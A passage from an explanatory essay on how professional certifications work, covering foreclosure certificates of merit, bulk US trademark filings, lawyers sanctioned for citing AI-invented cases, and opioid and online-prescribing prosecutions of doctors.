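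The legislature closed the gap in 2013, as MFY had recommended. Since August 30 of that year, a lawyer has had to file a "certificate of merit" with the complaint. Under the statute, *Certificate of merit in certain residential foreclosure actions*, the lawyer certifies that they have reviewed the facts of the case and the pertinent documents, and have consulted representatives of the lender, who are identified in the certificate.

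Filings rose despite the change, which should have cut them again if lawyers had still found these cases as hard to certify as they did in 2010. Filings reached 46,696 in 2013, almost the 2009 level, and in the first three court terms of 2014, roughly January to March, they were 39% higher than a year earlier. The court system's *2013 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* suggests that banks had become better able to meet the requirement. That may well be true, since banks had nearly three years to find their documents, and some of the new filings were probably cases they had held back. But lawyers may also have become comfortable signing a form that had once worried them. An independent check of a sample of certified cases could have distinguished between these explanations, but the court reports describe no such check.

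Lawyers also faced less risk than the form suggested. BHPP, a law firm that represents lenders, describes a case in which a trial judge decided that HSBC and its lawyers had relied on a robo-signer. He dismissed the foreclosure permanently and fined the bank $10,000 and its lawyers $5,000. An appeals court reversed the dismissal and both fines in 2013. According to the New York Appellate Digest, the same court has held that a homeowner cannot use defects in the certificate of merit to get a case dismissed for the lender's lack of standing.

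Baum's firm was an exception. It and its co-defendants paid $4 million, about $40 for each foreclosure it had filed, and its two leading lawyers agreed not to represent lenders in new foreclosures for two years. By then the firm had announced it was closing because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, had told loan servicers to stop using it.

### Twenty dollars a trademark application

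To register a trademark in the United States, a business usually has to submit a "specimen" showing that it is using the mark there, such as a photograph of the product with its label. Since August 2019, applicants based abroad have also needed a US-licensed lawyer. The lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry before filing, much as Rule 11 requires in court.

Companies that filed trademark applications in bulk for foreign sellers, many of them in China, now needed American lawyers and began looking for them almost immediately. According to one USPTO disciplinary order, people affiliated with a Shenzhen filing company contacted a California patent attorney in September 2019, a month after the rule took effect. Another order describes a lawyer who had business relationships with three such companies in succession over two years.

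IPethicsLaw, a blog on professional discipline in intellectual property, describes a lawyer who generally received $20 per application and handled up to 500 a month, for up to $10,000. At that volume, if he did nothing else, he could have spent 20 minutes on each application, earning $60 an hour. That might be enough time for a simple application with an honest client, but it isn't much for finding out whether a photograph from a seller on another continent is genuine.

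Another lawyer filed about 18,300 applications for Chinese agents. At 20 minutes each, they would have taken three years of full-time work. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *NY Attorney Suspended for Filing Over 18,000 U.S. Trademark Applications* quotes the 2022 order suspending him. The order found that he did not always review applications thoroughly enough because of the volume, and in particular that he had not made a reasonable inquiry into whether the specimens showed the marks in real commercial use.

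These lawyers took part in the filings, but some companies obtained a lawyer's details and did the signing themselves. In August 2025, the USPTO terminated more than 52,000 applications and registrations connected to one Chinese company, known as Seller Growth (USPTO, 2025). The agency found that the company had sought out US lawyers' cooperation, misused their credentials, faked their electronic signatures and submitted fake specimens. One lawyer was the attorney of record on more than 8,000 of the company's filings, according to Leydig (2025), a law firm. McGlynn's *USPTO Terminates Over 50,000 Trademark Applications and Registrations* dates the agency's first order against the company to September 2022, almost three years before the terminations.

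Other filings named lawyers who had nothing to do with them. In one USPTO case, the lawyer listed on an application confirmed that he was not the attorney of record. In January 2026 the agency threatened to sanction Shenzhen Huanyee, another filing company, over more than 19,000 submissions. Varona (2026), in *USPTO Seeks 'Serious Sanctions' For Chinese Co.'s 19K Apps*, reported that the submissions used the names of US lawyers who had not reviewed them, and that the company sometimes filed them three minutes or less apart.

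The USPTO has punished the lawyers as well as the companies. By the rule's fifth anniversary, it had publicly disciplined dozens of them, with penalties ranging from reprimands to exclusion from practice before the agency, according to IPethicsLaw's *The “U.S. Counsel Rule” Turns Five*. In a more recent order, a North Carolina lawyer received a public reprimand and 12 months' probation. Even so, the agency has warned lawyers that unlicensed people are "again" emailing them with offers to pay for the use of their credentials, although it believes only a small percentage of practitioners accept. In 2026, USPTO's *Fighting fraud* reported 11 more orders in six months, aimed at about 10,500 applications and registrations.

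The rule may have led many foreign applicants to hire a careful lawyer and file a better application, which disciplinary cases would not show. It also gave the USPTO someone in the United States to discipline. But it did not stop companies from filing fraudulent applications by the thousand, and it gave them a reason to buy or steal a lawyer's identity.

### Invented cases and Rule 11

A lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a brief can sign it without paying another professional to do so. But a lawyer who signs without checking that the cited cases exist has not made the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires. Lawyers who delegate research must also supervise it. The American Bar Association's Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, which most states have adopted in some form, require supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues and non-lawyer assistants meet professional standards.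 The association said in 2024 that these duties extend to the use of generative AI.

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline in federal court in New York. A lawyer at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman used ChatGPT for research and wrote a filing that relied on cases it had made up. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed for him without looking up any of the cases. *Pavelic* does not allow this kind of reliance on a partner or subordinate. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records both sanctions.

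Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since collected court decisions worldwide in which someone relied on content invented by AI. His database listed 2,184 decisions on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill. Many of these involve people without lawyers. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The increase shows little sign of deterrence, but it doesn't prove that the average lawyer has become more careless, because more lawyers now use AI and more opponents and judges check for invented cases.

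Sanctions have grown too. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon dismissed the claims and ordered two lawyers to pay a total of $110,204, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions*. Only $15,500 of that was a penalty, and the rest was the other side's legal fees. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the law firm that found their fake citations. An Alabama lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in fees, and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, having already imposed sanctions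 that ended the case.

Smaller sanctions are still common, and judges do not always punish everyone whose name is on the brief. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated professional-conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. One was local counsel, a Delaware lawyer who works with out-of-state lawyers on a case in the state's courts. He said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two but not on him, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. His candour may have deserved some credit, but a lawyer who gets a brief just before the deadline has little chance to check it, and local counsel who accept that arrangement contribute little more than a local licence.

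### Why the results differed

Personal liability cannot explain the differences by itself, because lawyers risked discipline in all of these settings. The steps required before signing varied much more. A New York foreclosure lawyer needed a named person at the bank to confirm the file, which often lacked proof of ownership. To lie, the lawyer had to invent a conversation that the bank employee could later deny. Many lawyers evidently preferred to let their cases stall. This is good evidence that a certification requirement can slow mass-produced work when the certification is hard to make honestly and lawyers see lying as dangerous.

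Trademark lawyers faced a similar problem, since checking a specimen properly could easily cost more than the $20 they received. But they didn't have to prove that they had checked. If a lawyer was reluctant, the filing company could use another lawyer or a stolen name. The companies set the volume and the price from abroad, where the USPTO's rules of professional conduct had little effect on them, so disciplining one lawyer did not necessarily reduce the number of applications.

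Checking whether a case exists is quick by comparison. A lawyer with access to a legal database can usually do it in a minute or two, so a brief with 30 citations might take an hour. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, that looking a citation up is the only way to know it is real, because no lawyer knows every past case. Lawyers who use specialised research tools still need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, though newer versions may do better. Lawyers who skip this step are mostly rushed or trust the software too much. They rarely face the problem the New York foreclosure lawyers had, which was that their clients could not find the documents they needed.

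Invented cases are also unusually easy for other people to catch. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every citation, and courts increasingly make the offender pay for the time spent checking. A homeowner is much less likely to find a false foreclosure affirmation. In the first year of New York's rule, two-thirds of homeowners in new cases attended their settlement conferences without a lawyer. Trademark applications have no opposing party when they are filed, and the USPTO appears to have caught the filing companies largely by finding patterns across thousands of submissions.

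Even in court, this advantage covers only the crudest errors. A real case that does not support the argument is harder to spot, because someone has to read it. The *Mata* entry in Charlotin's database lists seven misrepresented cases and ten fabricated ones. A 2026 state court rule quoted by UNC Law Library now requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Rule 11 already required about as much of lawyers in federal court. New York's affirmation had more effect at first because lawyers could not honestly sign it until they had contacted someone and received an answer, whereas a lawyer can add a sentence about citations to a brief without opening the cases.

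## When does a prescription count as a doctor's own judgment?

Lawyers who file papers they have not checked usually risk a fine or a suspension. A doctor who knowingly signs opioid prescriptions that serve no medical purpose can go to prison for decades under the same statute that applies to street dealers. Prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew the prescriptions served no medical purpose, whereas Daniel Bock had to show only that a lawyer's signature had misled him about the lawyer's review.

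### The federal rule and the pharmacist's check

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 restricts drugs that people can abuse, such as opioids and stimulants, which it calls controlled substances. It makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" distribute them "except as authorized". Doctors who register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) are authorized within limits set by a regulation, 21 CFR 1306.04(a) (eCFR, *Purpose of issue of prescription*). A prescription for a controlled substance must have "a legitimate medical purpose", and the practitioner who issues it must be acting in the usual course of professional practice. An order that fails this test is not legally a prescription, even if a licensed doctor signed it.

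The regulation also gives a "corresponding responsibility" to the pharmacist who fills the prescription. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid one faces the same kind of penalties as the doctor who wrote it. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) therefore describes the system as having at least two gatekeepers. The pharmacist can see the dose and may notice that one doctor's patients all arrive with the same prescription, despite not having been in the examination room. Unlike a clinic's staff, a pharmacist usually does not work for the doctor.

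### Dr. Moore's 800,000 tablets

The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Moore* (1975) that a registered doctor can be convicted as a drug dealer. Moore prescribed methadone, an addictive drug that doctors use to treat heroin addiction, in Washington, D.C. Between September 1971 and mid-February 1972, three local pharmacies filled 11,169 of his prescriptions, for about 800,000 tablets. On 54 days he wrote more than 100 prescriptions, which would leave less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

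New patients typically showed Moore their needle marks, some of them fake, and gave an unsupervised urine sample whose result he regularly ignored. He did not physically examine returning patients. He prescribed whatever quantity they asked for and charged according to the number of pills, from $15 for 50 to $50 for 150. One patient went from seven pills a day to more than 100.

The pharmacists did little to check Moore's prescribing. If the three pharmacies split his prescriptions evenly, each filled about 22 a day for five and a half months.

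Moore argued that, as a registered doctor, he could be prosecuted only for lesser offences meant for people in the legitimate drug trade. The appeals court agreed and reversed his conviction. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that registration authorises a doctor to act only "as a physician". It concluded that Moore had in effect acted as a large-scale "pusher", because he had barely examined patients, let them set their own doses and charged for tablets instead of treatment.

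At trial, Moore said he was testing a new treatment that saturated addicts with methadone so that heroin would have no effect. The jury did not believe him. After an earlier investigation he had agreed to take medical histories, examine patients properly and act on urine tests, and he admitted he had done none of this. That agreement made it hard to claim he did not know what proper treatment involved. But the Court did not decide how much a doctor has to know to be guilty, a question that stayed open for almost half a century.

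### What prosecutors must prove after *Ruan*

In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court combined the appeals of two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, whom juries had convicted of unauthorised prescribing. Both objected to the jury instructions on the state of mind required for conviction.

The government wanted a standard that depended partly on what a reasonable doctor would do. Prelogar, Polite and colleagues argued in *Brief for the United States* that a doctor who had made no objectively "honest effort" to stay within the rule should not escape conviction because of unreasonable personal views about prescribing. Otherwise, as SCOTUSblog summarises the argument, a doctor could decide that any volume of drugs counted as medicine.

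The Court rejected this standard because it would make guilt depend on the mind of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. Once a defendant produces some evidence that the prescribing was authorised, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew it was unauthorised or intended it to be. The Court required this because the crime is serious, the regulation is vague, and authorisation is all that separates useful medical work from drug dealing. All nine justices agreed that the convictions could not stand as they were, though three did not join the majority's reasoning.

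In *United States v. Ball*, Judge Richardson (2026) applied the current test to Kirsten Ball, a Virginia physician who prescribed large amounts of oxycodone, a strong opioid, from her home office. The regulation refers to the usual course of "his professional practice", and Ball argued that the jury should have measured her prescriptions against her own usual practice. The trial judge had removed the word "her" from the jury instructions to prevent that reading, and Richardson upheld the conviction. Whether a prescription is authorised depends on the profession's standards, which a doctor cannot change by consistently ignoring them. A doctor who prescribes outside those standards is guilty only if she knew she was doing so, and carelessness is not enough to convict her.

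The two parts are connected in practice because juries rarely have direct evidence of what a doctor believed. *Ruan* allows them to infer knowledge from circumstances, and the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the less likely they are to accept it.

### A clinic that ran on pre-signed prescriptions

A "pill mill" is a medical practice that prescribes controlled drugs in large volumes, usually for cash, with little or no real examination. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Talbot* (2026) describes one where the doctor was seldom present. Adrian Talbot founded Medex, a pain and addiction clinic in Slidell, Louisiana, in 2010. In 2015 he took a full-time job at a Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital about three and a half hours' drive away, and then visited Medex about once a week.

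The staff who remained could not legally prescribe the drugs, so Talbot filled out, printed and signed prescriptions in advance and stored them at the clinic. Staff saw the patients and handed out the prescriptions. One nurse practitioner resigned. Another, Max Martell, told Talbot he thought the clinic was issuing prescriptions unlawfully, and Talbot replied that he would "take care of it". Patients queued outside long before opening time, phoned to ask for larger prescriptions, and sold the ones they had.

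From February 2015 to August 2016, Talbot wrote more than 14,000 prescriptions for Medex patients, or about 170 for each weekly visit. If he had written them all at the clinic in an eight-hour day, he would have had less than three minutes for each. Some patients probably received several at once, so the time per patient may have been longer. The main problem was that Talbot had not seen the patients and could not have known how they were doing.

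In 2016 he hired a second doctor, Anil Prasad, to sign. Talbot still filled out the prescriptions, and Prasad signed them a day or two before the patients came in. Prasad later testified that he thought 80 to 90% of the doses were too high, but he signed anyway. Spending longer on each prescription would have changed little, since he was already signing against his own opinion. Including the prescriptions Prasad signed, the clinic supplied at least 1.2 million pills, an estimate the court calls extremely conservative.

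Medex stopped taking insurance in 2015 and required cash, but it told patients to keep using their insurance at the pharmacy. Insurers required a certification before they paid, and the clinic produced that on demand too. Staff completed forms assuring insurers that they had made a "complete assessment" of each patient. A jury convicted Talbot of drug offences and conspiracy to commit health care fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

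### How juries infer what the doctor knew

The best evidence of Talbot's knowledge was a written rule. Louisiana's medical board requires office visits for patients who receive controlled substances, and the VA had sent Talbot a letter reminding him of this. When he learned that he was under investigation, he altered records to make it look as if he had seen the patients, at one point claiming 72 in a day. He presumably did this because he knew he should have examined them.

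Money and repetition mattered more in the case of Shakeel Kahn, the other doctor in *Ruan*. After the Supreme Court's decision, the Tenth Circuit (2023) threw out all his convictions because of the faulty jury instructions. A second jury, given the correct test, convicted him on 17 of 21 counts. He received 25 years, and Judge Federico upheld the result in *United States v. Kahn* (2026).

Kahn ran clinics in Arizona and later Wyoming, where new patients paid $500 for a month's supply of oxycodone, made up of 120 15-milligram tablets and 120 30-milligram tablets. That equals 270 milligrams of morphine a day, three times the level federal guidelines then recommended avoiding. Kahn also accepted guns and a Harley-Davidson as payment. Visits in Arizona lasted five or ten minutes. One patient described paying, watching the staff run the cash through a counting machine, and then seeing Kahn, who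 already had the prescriptions printed.

Identical prescriptions are incriminating because pain patients differ in age, illness and tolerance for opioids, so a doctor who exercises judgment would be expected to give them different doses. Kahn discussed quantities by phone for people he had never met, and one patient, Paul Beland, recited a schedule for increasing each recruit's supply at every visit.

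The prices also fit a wholesale business better than a medical practice. Another patient, Deni Antelope, was present when her spouse told Kahn that oxycodone sold for about a dollar per milligram on the street. At that price, the $500 starting prescription was worth around $5,400. Antelope paid other people's fees and kept 90 of every 120 tablets, which would have sold for about $4,050.

Short visits are weaker evidence, since a doctor who knows a stable patient may need only a few minutes. The evidence is stronger when the records also describe something that did not happen. Judge Davis (2026), in *United States v. Shelton*, recounts that one patient spent nearly two hours at a Michigan clinic but only four minutes with the doctor, Bernard Shelton, and that they discussed the patient's health for less than a minute. Shelton's charts recorded physical examinations that this patient said never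 took place. Shelton also told him that he had to be careful because some patients were undercover police.

Shelton ignored signs that patients were misusing or selling their drugs. Several patients repeatedly tested negative for drugs he had prescribed, which can mean that a patient is selling them or using them up too quickly. Others were getting similar drugs from several doctors. No single sign proves a crime, but dozens make it harder to believe that a doctor simply missed them. The jury convicted Shelton on all 21 counts, and he received a 20-year sentence because one patient had died.

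### Doctors with real patients

Frank Parasmo kept detailed notes, generally examined patients, ordered drug tests and made referrals to specialists, so his New York practice did not look like a pill mill. Many of his patients had serious injuries, including one who had spent three weeks in a coma after a car accident. But Judge Sullivan (2026), in *United States v. Parasmo*, describes how he kept prescribing despite test results and warnings from other people that something was wrong. Maria Scalcione repeatedly tested negative for the oxycodone he prescribed her over 18 months. In October 2015 her sister told him that Scalcione was selling it, and in December he prescribed her 90 more pills.

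Parasmo's trial took place before *Ruan* was decided, and the judge told the jury that good faith meant "acting reasonably". The Second Circuit agreed that this instruction was wrong but upheld the conviction two to one, because the majority thought any properly instructed jury would have reached the same verdict. Judge Robinson dissented because she thought a jury could have believed that Parasmo was struggling to treat people who were both in pain and addicted. No jury had decided that question under the correct test, and the prosecutor had told the trial jury that it did not matter whether Parasmo "thought the prescription was okay".

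Robinson's objection is strong. Parasmo's careful notes show what he knew about his patients, but we would also expect such notes from a doctor who was trying to treat them. The majority's best answer is that he repeatedly recorded a plan to reduce a patient's dose and then increased it.

Other courts have been less willing to excuse the old jury instructions. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit overturned convictions at a clinic where untrained front-desk staff wrote prescriptions for the doctor to sign after each brief visit, because the jury might have based them only on breaches of professional norms. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit vacated all 861 of Joel Smithers's convictions and his 40-year sentence. In January 2026 the Fifth Circuit confirmed that instructions are inadequate if they let a jury convict without finding that the doctor knew the prescribing was unauthorised.

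Larkin (2023) asked whether the decision in *Ruan v. United States* was important or "merely sound and fury". The decision clearly mattered for doctors whose juries had heard the wrong test. It seems to matter less in flagrant cases, since juries that heard the correct test still convicted Kahn, Shelton and Talbot. However, appeals by convicted doctors provide no evidence about the cases that prosecutors dropped or never brought because they could not prove knowledge.

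### Did licensing or enforcement reduce prescribing?

Every doctor in these cases had a licence when the prescribing began, so licensing did not prevent it. In Moore's time, the federal government had to register any doctor whose state allowed them to prescribe. It could revoke the registration only if the doctor lost the state licence, lied on the application or was convicted of a drug felony. In 1974, Congress made registrations easier to revoke.

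Shelton prescribed fewer doses of controlled substances after two DEA agents visited him in September 2015. For years he had averaged more than 150,000 a month. He prescribed over 120,000 in the month before the visit, and about 74,000 a month from then until the end of 2016. This drop of more than a third came well before any trial, and prosecutors used it as evidence that he had known the earlier prescriptions were improper. It also suggests that an inspection can change a doctor's behaviour quickly, although the jury convicted him for some of the prescriptions he wrote after the visit.

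Patients can go elsewhere, so a fall in prescriptions at one clinic does not mean that fewer drugs reached the public. When some Arizona pharmacies stopped filling Kahn's prescriptions, he opened the clinic in Wyoming and some of his patients followed him there. The pharmacists had done what the regulation requires, which made his business less convenient, but they could not stop him from signing prescriptions.

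### Does prosecution deter proper treatment?

Doctors have long worried that they could be prosecuted for treating difficult patients. The Prettyman Commission, quoted in *Moore*, found that many physicians refused to use narcotics to treat addicts because they feared prosecution, and mostly avoided addicts altogether. Congress responded in 1970 by having health officials determine appropriate methods for treating addiction, so that doctors who followed those methods would be safe from prosecution.

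*Ruan* addresses the same concern, which the Court called "overdeterrence". When a rule is vague and the penalty is severe, cautious doctors may avoid lawful treatment that is close to what the rule prohibits. Parasmo told an investigator that neither the physician who shared his office nor a number of other doctors he had spoken to prescribed pain medication, and that more and more pain patients were coming to him. One would expect this if doctors were avoiding these patients out of fear, but those doctors may simply have thought that opioids were bad treatment.

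Honest doctors now have a good defence. According to SCOTUSblog, even a doctor who prescribes far more opioids than normal cannot be convicted if the jury thinks the doctor may have believed this was helping patients. The convictions described here also involved much more than prescribing a high dose. But a defence at trial does little to reassure a doctor who fears being investigated at all. Shelton's first trial began in 2019 and his third ended in 2023. An innocent doctor could go through the same process, and might reasonably stop treating chronic pain to avoid that risk.

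### Why careless sign-off is usually not a crime

In a 2016 article cited in a Cato Institute commentary on *Ruan v. United States*, Kelly Dineen and James DuBois divided doctors who misprescribe into the careless, the corrupt and those compromised by impairment. The criminal test is aimed at corrupt doctors, but it can also cover a doctor who knows that a prescription has no medical basis and makes no extra money from it.

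Suppose a doctor signs a hundred renewals that a nurse prepared and misses a dangerous dose in one of them. A reasonable doctor would have caught it, but this doctor believed the prescription was proper. The judge in Ball's trial told the jury it could not infer knowledge from a mistake, negligence or carelessness. The injured patient can still sue for malpractice, where falling below the profession's standard of care is enough, and the state medical board can discipline the doctor.

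Those remedies depend on someone noticing. A patient who wants the pills, or sells them, is unlikely to complain, and a board that investigates has to rely partly on records the doctor controls. When Arizona's board began investigating Kahn, he and his wife added false information to patients' files.

Delegating prescribing is a crime only if the doctor knows that the prescribing is outside professional limits. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reports that prosecutors charged George Naum over a nurse who prescribed controlled substances without a doctor's supervision. They contended that he knew about it and did not try to stop it. A jury convicted him, but the jury instructions had not required proof that he knew the prescribing was outside professional limits. After *Ruan*, the Supreme Court vacated the conviction and sent the case back for the Fourth Circuit to consider those instructions.

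Explicit rules and warnings therefore make empty sign-off easier to punish. Talbot had received a letter about office visits, and Parasmo had received written warnings from insurers, pharmacies and the state medical society. Doctors who never asked how often they must see patients could have a better defence than those who looked it up. Some courts limit this advantage by telling juries they may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

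## Can a doctor lawfully prescribe from an online questionnaire?

From the late 1990s, internet pharmacies paid doctors to approve prescriptions using only an online form. Nobody at these businesses had met the customers, whereas Adrian Talbot's staff met the patients who collected his pre-signed prescriptions. In 2008, Congress banned doctors from prescribing controlled substances on the basis of a form alone. For other drugs, including the popular weight-loss injections, the law depends on the state where the patient is, and California is among the states that allow it.

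### The doctors behind the first internet pharmacies

Clayton Fuchs ran several online pharmacies around 2000. At one of them, Friendly Pharmacy, customers filled in an online profile and requested a drug, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *USA, et al v. Fuchs* (2006). The pharmacy then generated a completed prescription and sent it to a doctor, who signed it without speaking to the customer.

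At Main Street Pharmacy, an Oklahoma City doctor named Ricky Joe Nelson approved most of the orders. The pharmacy paid him $40 to $70 for each prescription he approved, so he earned nothing for refusing one. At five minutes per approval, he would have made $480 to $840 an hour. The Tenth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2004, noting that he approved 90 to 95% of requests and never examined anyone.

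Nelson refused 5 to 10% of requests, several times the rate of Ralph Gulko, the debt-collection lawyer at Pressler and Pressler. Still, a doctor who has only a form can reject answers that look wrong but cannot tell whether plausible ones are true. Nelson also turned down customers in Oklahoma and one or two other states because he held medical licences there, presumably to avoid the boards that could discipline him. A judge sentenced him to 51 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Internet Doctor Sentenced to Over 4 Years in Prison* (2002). The DEA counted more than 38,000 prescriptions for controlled substances at Fuchs's pharmacies.

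One of Fuchs's customers was Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old from La Mesa, California, who died in February 2001 after overdosing on the opioid painkiller Vicodin. His mother, Francine Haight, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that he had told the pharmacy he was 21 and had back pain from a car accident. He also named his doctor as "Dr. Thomas", a name he had invented from his own middle name. Robert Ogle, another of Fuchs's doctors, prescribed the drug without seeing him. Checking Ryan's driving licence or trying to phone Dr. Thomas would have exposed the story. A physical examination might not have, because back pain is hard to disprove.

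Jon Opsahl, a doctor who prescribed over the internet, similarly argued in his own defence that a doctor can judge pain as well by phone as in person, according to KFF Health News' *Washington Post Examines Internet-Sales of Prescription Medications*. He was right that meeting patients does not stop them from lying, and some of Dr. Moore's methadone patients had faked their needle marks in person. But a doctor on the phone can ask a follow-up question, whereas the doctors who signed for Fuchs had no contact with customers.

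By the middle of the decade this was a large industry. The DEA's *Implementation of the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008* (2009) describes three participants: an organiser who ran the website without a DEA registration, a doctor and a pharmacy. Organisers often recruited doctors who had large debts or were retired and wanted extra income, and paid them per prescription. Some doctors reviewed questionnaires, while others reviewed faxed "medical records" or a history that the website's staff had taken by phone.

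The pharmacists, who are supposed to check prescriptions independently, had joined the business. Thirty-four pharmacies that supplied these websites dispensed more than 98 million doses of hydrocodone, the opioid in Vicodin, in 2006. That is about 2.9 million each, or 33 times as much as an average pharmacy. Some had stopped serving walk-in customers.

### One examination, and seven exceptions

Congress responded with the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008. Under the Act, a prescription for a controlled substance issued over the internet is valid only if the prescriber has examined the patient in person at least once, or is temporarily covering for a colleague who has evaluated the patient within the past 24 months. The prescription must still have a legitimate medical purpose, and Congress specified that a single examination does not prove this.

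Even before the Act, the lack of an examination had always been strong evidence that a prescription was improper, as the DEA explained in the Federal Register (2020). The Act made prescribing without an examination a violation in itself. This violation is easier to prove than the knowledge *Ruan* requires, because a doctor may sincerely hold unusual views about opioids but can hardly be mistaken about whether they ever met the patient.

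The requirement is also easy to satisfy. The DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) confirms that after one in-person examination, the same doctor can prescribe controlled substances to that patient remotely for an unlimited time, even if the visit was about something else. A doctor who examined someone's sprained ankle in 2015 could prescribe them a sedative by phone in 2026, provided the prescription was otherwise proper.

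The Act has seven exceptions for telemedicine, which it defines as remote care in which the practitioner communicates with the patient, or with a professional treating the patient, through an approved telecommunications system. They cover:

- patients in a registered hospital or clinic;
- patients who are with another registered practitioner;
- the Indian Health Service and tribal providers;
- public health emergencies;
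- practitioners with a special DEA registration;
- certain emergencies involving Veterans Affairs patients;
- other circumstances that the Attorney General and the health secretary jointly approve.

The special registration was meant for practitioners with a "legitimate need" to treat patients they had not examined. Congress ordered the Attorney General to write the regulations, and the DEA, which is responsible for that work, finished them 18 years later.

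### The waiver and its extensions

In March 2020 the DEA used the emergency exception to waive the examination during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the emergency was about to end, it proposed permanent rules, received 38,369 comments, and extended the waiver instead. It has relied on the joint-approval exception since then.

| Issued | Measure | Remote prescribing allowed until |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Two DEA letters | End of the public health emergency |
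| May 2023 | First extension | November 11, 2023, or a year later for existing patients |
| October 2023 | Second extension | December 31, 2024 |
| November 2024 | Third extension | December 31, 2025 |
| December 2025 | Fourth extension | December 31, 2026 |
| December 2026 | Permanent rule | August 15, 2027, then by special registration |

The waiver requires a live audio-video encounter to prescribe controlled substances, so prescribing from a form alone was never legal under it. The one exception is that a doctor may prescribe certain drugs for opioid addiction after an audio-only call. Done and Cerebral, which prescribed stimulants in high volume, expanded while the waiver was in force.

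As of early December 2026, the fourth extension still applies. It lets any practitioner with a DEA registration prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V, the federal categories for controlled substances with accepted medical uses. Schedule II, the most tightly restricted of these, includes oxycodone and the stimulant Adderall. Separate rules for opioid-addiction treatment and Veterans Affairs patients have been in effect since December 31, 2025.

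The permanent rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), temporary authority to prescribe through a live telecommunications system continues until August 15, 2027. Practitioners who apply for a special registration by that date can keep prescribing by video while they wait for a decision. The DEA expects to open applications by June 15, which leaves practitioners two months to apply.

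There will be two main registrations. One will cover Schedules III to V, which include the sedative Xanax and the addiction treatment buprenorphine. The other will add Schedule II and be limited to seven specialties, such as psychiatry and oncology. Kuntz (2026) reports in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* that registrants will also need a $55 DEA registration for each state where they have patients. They must check state databases of controlled-substance prescriptions, which can show whether a patient is getting similar drugs from someone else.

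The DEA dropped several of the stricter provisions it had proposed in January 2025. One would have limited telemedicine to half of a registrant's Schedule II prescriptions, another would have required the prescriber and patient to be in the same state for those drugs, and a third would have created a separate registration for telemedicine platforms. Without that registration, the rule regulates the individual prescriber more directly than the company that may recruit the patients, design the software and set the pay. A company could replace a disciplined prescriber, much as trademark filing companies could replace their lawyers. Pharmacies do not have to begin reporting data on these prescriptions until 2028, and prescribers not until 2032.

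### The drugs the Act does not cover

None of this applies to drugs that are not controlled substances. When the DEA implemented the Act, it said these drugs made up about 90% of US prescriptions. They include antidepressants, erectile-dysfunction pills, contraceptives and semaglutide, the weight-loss drug sold as Wegovy. Each state decides what a doctor must do before prescribing them.

The states disagreed from the start. MyDoc.com, an Indiana company that offered diagnosis and prescriptions online, began treating Indiana patients in November 2001. Reed recounts in *Cybermedicine* that when it expanded to Illinois, regulators there ordered it to stop within six months.

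California was once aggressive about online prescribing. In 2005 a Colorado doctor, Christian Hageseth, approved an online order for the antidepressant fluoxetine from John McKay, a student in California who later killed himself. Hageseth's Colorado licence was already restricted because of earlier internet prescribing. He argued that he believed he could still renew existing prescriptions online, and that McKay had stated on the questionnaire that he had taken the drug before. California prosecuted Hageseth for practising there without a licence, a charge that did not depend on how carefully he had read the questionnaire. A state appeals court let the case proceed although he had prescribed from Colorado.

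In 2019, California amended section 2242 of its Business and Professions Code to allow asynchronous prescribing, in which the patient and prescriber never speak live. A doctor must still carry out an "appropriate prior examination", but can do it with a questionnaire if the care meets the usual professional standard. In Arkansas, under section 17-80-403 of the state code, an internet questionnaire alone cannot establish the professional relationship that a doctor needs before prescribing remotely, and neither can emails or text messages. A website that prescribes from questionnaires in California therefore has to arrange some live contact for a new patient in Arkansas.

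### Websites that rent their doctors

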